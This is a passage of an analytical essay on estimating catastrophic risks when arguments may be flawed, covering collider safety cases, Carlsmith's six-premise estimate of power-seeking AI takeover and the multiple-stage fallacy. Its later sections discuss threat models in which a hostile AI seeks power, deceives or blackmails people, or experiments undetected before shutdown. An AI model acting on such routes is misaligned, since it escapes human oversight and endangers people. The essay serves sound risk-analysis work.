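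"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as its example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the planet's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. But the paper's three categories of failure (theory, model and calculation) can overlap. Kelvin's model was also wrong, because he assumed that heat moves through the interior only by conduction. The engineer John Perry objected in 1895 that a partly fluid interior would allow a much greater age.

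In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, only the model was wrong. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction of lithium-7. A much smaller mistake can make a calculation wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical study of biomedical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower limit, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They guess that a single simple calculation has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, basing this partly on the 1 to 2% of drug doses that hospitals get wrong.

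Newer counts find many more mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used an AI system to check 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes in each. Depending on the conference or journal, 24 to 36% of the papers had at least one mistake that might affect the results or their interpretation. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the reported mistakes they checked, and the system missed 40% of the errors researchers planted to test it.

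Most mistakes do not make a paper's conclusion false. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from that leading journal into a language that computers can check. Seven were false as printed, mostly because a trivial assumption was missing. By October 2026, after corrections, 40 of the 50 theorems had machine-checked proofs. P(not A) should therefore count only the flaws that undermine the conclusion. One in 1,000 is probably too low for an ordinary paper, but it could be too high for a result that rivals have tried hard to refute.

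Machine checking almost eliminates calculation errors, but only in the version that the computer checks. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its machine-checked counterpart, and finds that one estimate needs four extra derivatives on paper and five in the checked version. The theorem is correct, but the check doesn't establish that every line of the written argument is right. It also can't show that the equations describe a real fluid, or a real molecular machine, accurately enough.

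### The collider cases

*Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as its test case, the particle accelerator that CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of strange matter that would convert everything they touched into more strange matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. The comparison isn't exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates flies off at great speed, while a head-on collision in an accelerator can create debris slow enough to stay on Earth.

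Physicists had already made the cosmic-ray argument for an earlier machine, the RHIC collider at Brookhaven in New York State. One analysis put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the reported risk.

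RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They reasoned that if such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and from this they calculated an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that this correction contained a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's chance of surviving long enough to produce observers doesn't depend on when it formed. In an extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for finding loopholes and applied the formation-date argument only to vacuum collapse, which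 would also destroy places where planets had yet to form.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had already criticised the RHIC safety case for a different reason in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied the published limits on the risk by the world's population. One group of physicists had called a limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years "safe and stringent", but it allows for up to 120 expected deaths. A second group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, and their revised limit of 1 in 100,000 still allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

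Kent guesses at how they went wrong. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules that out. But if the risk were 1 in 10,000, we would expect only about one such strangelet, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

These were upper limits, and Kent stresses that the real risk could be zero. The theoretical case against dangerous strangelets was strong, and RHIC ran without causing a disaster. Kent objected that the physicists had presented weak limits as sufficient on their own. The published version of Kent's paper also needed correcting because it gave one of the limits as twice its true value.

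For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for more work before CERN relied on the safety report.

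### Does the reasoning apply to everything?

Ord presented the argument at an Oxford conference in July 2008. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had worked on the safety case, objected that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error could apply "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, since people can recover from other mistakes. When asked to name another such experiment, he could not.

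That reply is incomplete, because anyone can imagine a way for a harmless action to end the world. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* makes fun of the reasoning by applying it to a jar of tomato sauce, and imagines invisible aliens who will destroy the Earth unless CERN switches on the collider.

The written paper has a better answer. Dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The aliens illustrate this, since it is equally easy to imagine aliens who hate colliders. Black holes were different because some serious theories predicted that the LHC could make them, and no theory predicted a disaster from leaving it off. The objection therefore works only against people who use the formula without a mechanism. It also shows that readers can't use the formula to judge how plausible a mechanism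 is.

Reason later reported Ord's own estimate of the risk of disaster from the LHC as between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, those figures imply a 0.1% to 10% chance of disaster given a flaw. The upper end is hard to defend, because a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself mean that dangerous black holes exist. The LHC's safe operation since then hardly tests the estimate, because even with a 1 in 10,000 risk, it would almost certainly have run without disaster.

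### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

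Teller and two co-authors wrote up the full argument the following year. A fire can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses energy. They assumed that nitrogen fuses very readily, which exaggerates the danger, and found that hot air would always radiate energy faster than fusion supplied it. Even so, they acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rate and found that the rate was lower than Teller's group had assumed.

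This argument was much better than one that merely produced a small number. Its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, so a moderate error would not have changed the answer, and later measurements directly tested the weakest assumption. The Castle Bravo designers worked in the same field but had no such safeguard against the reaction they left out.

According to a 1959 magazine interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is roughly 7,000 expected deaths. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that the analysis left no room for a meaningful probability. Bethe was giving P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument was sound,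 and he was right about the physics. But someone deciding in 1945, before the measurements, also needed to estimate the chance that the argument was wrong and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

### The number that no calculation supplies

P(X|not A) is the hardest term to estimate, because a calculation shows only what follows if its assumptions hold. Ord and colleagues say that people have very little idea what value to give it in the collider case. The table varies only this term, keeping the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, as in the invented example.

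| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

A reasonable way to choose a value is to ignore the argument and ask what the remaining evidence would support. If it would support a 50% chance of the event, a number near the top of the table makes sense. For a strange event that needs several unlikely things to be true, a number near the bottom makes more sense. The kind of flaw also matters. An arithmetic error might change a risk by a factor of two, while a failed theory could leave almost nothing of the original estimate.

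### Assemblers, in both directions

The formula lowers very high probabilities just as it raises very low ones. The examples here use invented numbers. Let X be the claim that somebody could eventually build a programmable assembler, and suppose a critic publishes a proof that X is false. A reader who is 90% sure the proof is sound, and would give X a 60% chance if it is not, should give X a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Suppose instead that an advocate's calculations make X 99% likely if they are sound. A reader who is 70% sure they are sound, and would give X a 30% chance if they are not, should give X a probability of about 78%.

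A typical weakness of impossibility proofs is that they must cover every possible design. Computer scientists face this problem when trying to prove that no fast method exists for solving some puzzle. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, criticise a published proof of this kind for making an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. Smalley also made an assumption about all possible methods when he claimed that guided reactions need something like an enzyme and a liquid, and the silicon experiments have since found exceptions.

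The model is the weakest part of the calculations in favour of assemblers, as the unreliable simulations of the diamond and silicon reactions showed. Given that record, 1 in 1,000 would be far too low an estimate of the chance that any long chain of such calculations contains a serious flaw. A flawed calculation can also be too pessimistic, as the one for the silicon experiments was.

### Independent arguments

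A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can hold when the first one fails. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if both are flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, which adds 1 in 100 million to the risk. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the added risk is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher.

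The history of the black-hole question shows why it is useful to have several arguments. An early assurance was that present-day accelerators could not make black holes at all, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind this claim. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating, while its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays.

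Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, supplied the analysis behind the later report. They argue in stages, each covering the case where the previous one fails. They first give reasons to expect that tiny black holes would evaporate almost instantly. They then suppose that the black holes are stable and electrically charged. Cosmic rays would have made black holes like these that stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival counts against any danger from them. Finally, they suppose that the black holes are stable and neutral, although the physics that would neutralise them would also make them evaporate. Such black holes would either grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies, or grow fast enough to have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

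Kent warns that theoretical and observational arguments are less independent than they look, because physicists need theory to work out what cosmic rays should have done. Kent's earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* called for a separate group to play devil's advocate and search for flaws in the safety case. People who share a method tend to overlook the same mistakes, so such a group is most useful if its members come from outside.

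Several partly independent arguments support the possibility of some kind of assembler. Even if every calculation in *Nanosystems* were wrong, living cells would still copy themselves and the silicon results would still hold. CBN Nano's three experimental papers provide less independent support than three papers normally would, because they use the same kind of apparatus and largely the same way of identifying products. A mistake in how the company's researchers interpret their microscope images could therefore affect all three.

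## Combining disputed steps into one probability

An argument with several likely steps can still have an unlikely conclusion. If the conclusion needs steps A, B and C, the probability that all three hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probability that steps A, B and C all hold is the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both A and B. This is the chain rule, and it is exact for any number of steps in any order. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, the chance that all five hold is 17%.

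Making each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps matters most when one step makes another easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, and that the chance of somebody building a self-copying nanofactory is 40% if the takeoff happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a nanofactory is then 15.5%. Multiplying 30% by 15.5% puts the chance of both happening at less than 5%, but the right answer is 30% × 40%, or 12%. The mistake is easy to make because people usually ask whether anybody will build a nanofactory, and 15.5% is the right answer to that question.

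### Carlsmith's six premises

In the best-known calculation of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power that nobody meant them to have and cause an existential catastrophe. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. Each of his premises assumes the earlier ones.

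Carlsmith published the numbers that twelve reviewers gave in response. Their combined probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who explains it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the lowest from David Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their medians.

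| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% | 30% |
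| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | above 77% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Assemblers and engineered diseases do not appear in any of the premises. The physical claims are mostly in the fifth premise, where Carlsmith discusses how a system might develop technology or acquire weapons, and notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and experiments. A reader who becomes convinced that nanomachines are impossible should therefore lower Carlsmith's 40% for that premise somewhat, but not to zero, because Carlsmith also discusses hacking, persuasion, hired labour and existing weapons.

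In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but he didn't publish a new number for each premise. Progress in AI since 2021 has made the first two premises more probable. Raising them to 95% and 100% and leaving the others unchanged would bring his total to 9.4%, so his estimate could rise by about that much without any change in his views on alignment or on what an AI could build.

In late 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This is his latest public figure, and it is harder to interpret because he gave no date or breakdown and the claim is broader than the one in his report.

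### Stages that multiply to almost nothing

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this one tend to give answers that are far too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each a probability of about 50%, which multiply to about 1.6%.

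Trump's win is only weak evidence against the 2% estimate, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky gives better evidence. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Both numbers are conditional on the first four successes, so comparing them tests the conditional probabilities directly, though only once.

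Yudkowsky gives three causes, and they need different remedies.

If the outcome can happen even though a listed stage fails, multiplying the stages' probabilities leaves those cases out. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower limit for this reason. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He originally added only a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares that he doubted they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%, still far below Soares's 77%.

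**Failure to condition.** Stages often succeed or fail for a common reason. Suppose it is equally likely that we live in a world where some technology is easy or in one where it is hard. In the easy world each of five steps has a 95% chance, and in the hard world each has a 45% chance. Every step taken alone then has a 70% chance, and multiplying the five gives 17%. The true answer is

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.40

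Each success is evidence that the world is the easy one. After four steps have succeeded, the fifth has a 93% chance of success. Yudkowsky adds that people who know the rule still make this mistake, because imagining four surprising successes changes their minds much less than seeing them would.

**Reluctance to give high probabilities.** Yudkowsky calculates that the markets' 74% implied roughly 90% for one of Trump's two remaining stages and 80% for the other. He remarks that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them. If a claim that deserves 90% is split into 20 stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99.5%. Someone who thinks a careful person should never go above 95% will end up with 36% at most.

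Soares suspects that this reluctance explains much of Carlsmith's result. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50%, so the combined probability of *n* stages tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares's own estimate also fell when he used more premises. He got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument, guessed that six premises would give him less, and got 69%.

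Some of the other answers also suggest that multiplying lowers the total. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave six numbers whose product is 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. But a direct estimate can include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and the superforecasters' gap may arise because multiplying a group's medians can give a number that few of its members believe. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first gives them 10% and 100%, the second 100% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But the first two people each have a total of 10%, so the median total is 10%.

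### Why Carlsmith multiplies anyway

Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report. He replies that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions must hold. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many conditions.

As a check, he restated the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If he had been drifting towards 50% on every premise, the shorter version should have given a much higher probability. The check is weak, though, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and says he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

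In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith adds that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. Multiplying is appropriate for the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. When several premises share a cause, he would make the cause a premise. Silver would then have asked first how good a campaigner Trump was, and then how likely a good campaigner and a poor one would each be to win the nomination. This is sound advice, and it directly addresses the second of Yudkowsky's causes. It would also change Carlsmith's own calculation. Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would probably also be able to disempower humanity, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise because the two were more closely connected than his numbers reflected.

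Jeff Kaufman made a different defence after Yudkowsky called his estimate of whether cryonics would work an "egregious" case of the fallacy. He wrote that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is reasonable, because a few famous failures are not enough to judge the method. A fair test would compare many forecasts made in stages with direct forecasts of the same events.

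The strongest reason to break an argument into steps is that a single probability hides what people disagree about. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous one, both put the total risk at about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, and a 95% chance of serious damage if they did and the other early premises held. The anonymous reviewer put these chances at 90% and 10%. If both became certain that people could build such systems by 2070 and changed no other estimate, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would rise from 2.3% to 2.5%.

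The breakdown also explains how Thorstad could arrive at a risk more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. A factor of 400 comes from the third premise and a factor of 80 from the fifth. Thorstad (2026) still presses the objection behind the factor of 400 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which examines the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes this thesis in a form strong enough for the argument to work. People who disagree with him therefore know to defend that thesis rather than a claim about laboratories or molecules.

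His total deserves less trust than his objection, for the same reason as in the collider reports. If there is even a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 5%, the overall risk is at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his figure.

### Conditions for disaster and conditions for survival

Carlsmith also restated his argument in terms of survival, in case readers were biased towards giving low probabilities to alarming claims. In this version humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the six premises fails, and the probability of this is 95%. Soares answered that this can't correct the multiple-stage fallacy, because catastrophe still requires all six premises to hold. He suggested listing what survival requires instead. It might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have illustrative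 probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, since a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy version of the problem. He is right, and both kinds of argument tend to blur the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions. The probability that all the conditions hold is a lower limit on the probability of the outcome if together they are sufficient for it, and an upper limit if each is necessary. Carlsmith's premises are sufficient for catastrophe, so 5% is a lower limit on the risk. Soares's conditions would put an upper limit of 22.5% on survival, and so a lower limit of 77.5% on the risk, but only if each is strictly necessary. Anyone who multiplies a list of steps should say which kind of list it is. People often present a merely sufficient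 list, such as one detailed story of a takeover, and treat its product as the whole risk.

### The same error with many routes

Arguments that need only one of several routes to work can go wrong in the opposite direction. The probability that at least one route succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

where each *p* is the chance that a route works given that the earlier ones failed. Ten routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that one succeeds. If each deserved only 1%, the answer would be under 10%. A reader who feels that calling anything less than 5% likely is arrogant can be led to near certainty by a long enough list, just as a reader who avoids numbers above 95% can be led to near zero by a long enough list of stages. Soares makes the same point about coin-flip probabilities, which drive six alternative routes to 63 in 64.

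Errors in combining probabilities are usually harder to spot when an argument lists alternative routes to catastrophe, because people rarely write the numbers down. Somebody who says that an AI could use nanotechnology, disease, hacking, persuasion or something nobody has thought of invites the listener to add up the probabilities. Adding them is correct only if no two routes could both work. The list may also count one route several times. For example, hiring people over the internet, deceiving them and blackmailing them all depend on getting human help unnoticed. And if nine routes have failed, whatever stopped them may well stop the tenth.

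Whether the error overstates or understates the risk depends on what the list is used to calculate. Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that four survival stories would fail to get the risk of destruction, so any reluctance to rate a failure as very likely would have made that risk too low.

### Experiments on splitting a claim

Psychologists have measured how the description of a claim changes the probability people give it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting, into branches. People were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out. Adding detail to some or all of the branches had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made people think that kind of failure was more important.

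Tversky and Koehler (1994) give a general account of such results in *Support Theory*. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the cases a hypothesis covers raises its judged probability, and listing the cases the alternative covers lowers it. People typically judge a death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" to be more likely than one from "a natural cause", although the two are the same. The effect is stronger when people judge a probability than when they judge a frequency.

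The effect doesn't always go this way. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the judged probabilities of the parts sometimes added up to less than that of the whole and sometimes to more. An evaluator can therefore expect that splitting a claim will often change the answer, but can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount.

These experiments split an event into alternatives, so they are direct evidence for the error with many routes and only indirect evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy. They bear on the fallacy because a list of stages is also a list of ways to fail. Listing six stages unpacks the alternative, that no catastrophe happens, and on Tversky and Koehler's account that should make the catastrophe seem less likely. Listing six weapons an AI might use unpacks the catastrophe and should make it seem more likely.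 An advocate and a critic who know the same facts can therefore each produce a bias by choosing which side to describe in detail.

The fault-tree result is a problem for both of them. If people hardly notice a missing branch, a longer and more careful list may only make them feel that it is complete. A partial remedy is to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly before looking at any breakdown, then in stages, then as a set of ways to survive, and to investigate any differences between the estimates. Good Judgment similarly asked its superforecasters whether multiplying their numbers gave a different answer from estimating the risk directly. Asking for frequencies, as in "In how many of 100 worlds like this one would the AI succeed?", may also help, because it reminds people that the answers have to add up to 100.

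### A worked example with three routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters can depend both on conditions that must all hold and on conditions that can replace one another. The following example includes both kinds, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody builds a capable, hostile AI. If built, the AI has three independent ways to destroy humanity. The first depends on a disputed technology, say molecular assemblers, and has a 10% chance of success. The other two have chances of 20% and 30%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 49.6%, so the total risk is 0.2 × 0.496, or about 9.9%.

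Suppose a chemist proves that assemblers are impossible. The chance that one of the other two routes works is 44%, so the total falls only to 8.8%. Ruling out a route with a 10% chance of success lowers the risk by about one percentage point, because in many of the cases where that route would have worked, another would have worked too.

If the argument had required assemblers, with no other route, the total would have been 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and the proof would have reduced it to zero. The same proof barely changes the total when other routes are allowed. An author who insists on one vivid mechanism is therefore defending a claim that is less probable from the start and easier to refute. This calculation is a numerical version of the earlier test of removing a step and seeing what is left.

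Proof that assemblers are feasible can change the total more than proof that they are not. Suppose the 10% for the first route came from a 20% chance that assemblers are practically feasible and a 50% chance that the AI would succeed with them if they are. Proof that they are feasible would raise the first route to 50% and the total by 4.5 points, to 14.4%. Proof that they are infeasible would lower the total by only 1.1 points. Someone who argues that assemblers can't matter much because the AI has other options has considered only the case in which they prove infeasible.

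The three routes were independent, which is seldom realistic. Suppose all of them need the same thing, for instance that the AI can run its own experiments for months before anybody switches off its computers. Give this shared assumption a 50% chance. If it holds, each route is twice as likely to work as before, and if it fails, none can work. Each route taken alone still has its original 10%, 20% or 30% chance, but the total is now

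0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.081

or 8.1%. It has fallen because the successes now bunch together. Several routes tend to work in the same worlds, where one would have been enough, and none works in the others. A shared cause had the opposite effect on the five steps that all had to hold, where it raised the answer from 17% to 40%. Ignoring shared causes therefore tends to make required steps look too improbable together and alternative routes look too safe a bet.

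| What people learn | Total if the routes are independent | Total if they share an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| The first route can't work | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| The shared assumption is true | – | 16.2% |
| The shared assumption is false | – | 0% |
| Nobody will build a hostile AI | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows where research would be most useful. Refuting the first route lowers the total by half a percentage point, while settling the shared assumption either doubles the total or reduces it to zero. A critic would therefore do better to study how long an AI could experiment undetected than to work on the chemistry of one device. People can also influence whether the shared assumption holds by monitoring how AI systems use laboratories and computers.

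The 20% at the start matters just as much, since the total is proportional to it. A reader who thinks a hostile AI is half as likely should halve every number in the table.

### One figure or a range

A person who has to act before the disputes are settled needs a single probability. In the example with the shared assumption, that probability is 8.1%, the average of 16.2% and zero weighted by the chance of each. Whether the action is worthwhile depends on that average and on the costs, so the range "0 to 16%" without the weights is not enough to decide.

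A single probability is a poor way to tell other people what you believe. Someone who hears only "8%" can't tell that one discovery would reduce the estimate to zero. When most of the uncertainty comes from one unanswered question, it is clearer to give a probability for each possible answer and the risk if that answer is right. For example, the 8% could be presented as a 16% risk if an AI could experiment undetected and no risk if it couldn't, with the two equally likely. Readers who disagree about those odds can then substitute their own.

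A range is also better when the result depends on modelling choices that nobody can defend precisely. For a 20-year ban on advanced AI that postponed large medical benefits, the earlier calculation put the break-even risk of extinction at 9%. The invented total is 9.9% if the routes are independent and 8.1% if they share an assumption, so whether the ban is justified depends on that choice and the case is too close to call. For a 90-day delay, the break-even risk was 1.1% even with large benefits. Both totals are far above that, so the choice doesn't affect the conclusion.

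Ranges can mislead as well. If each of five steps has a probability between 70% and 90%, their combined probability is between 17% and 59%, but reaching either end requires all five guesses to be wrong in the same direction. That is plausible if one attitude, such as general optimism about technology, lies behind all the guesses, and very unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to 40% by using low and high estimates for every premise. Drawing each premise's probability at random from its range narrowed the result somewhat, but he notes that this misses some connections between premises. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day, so there is little point in arguing over whether the answer is 5% or 6%.
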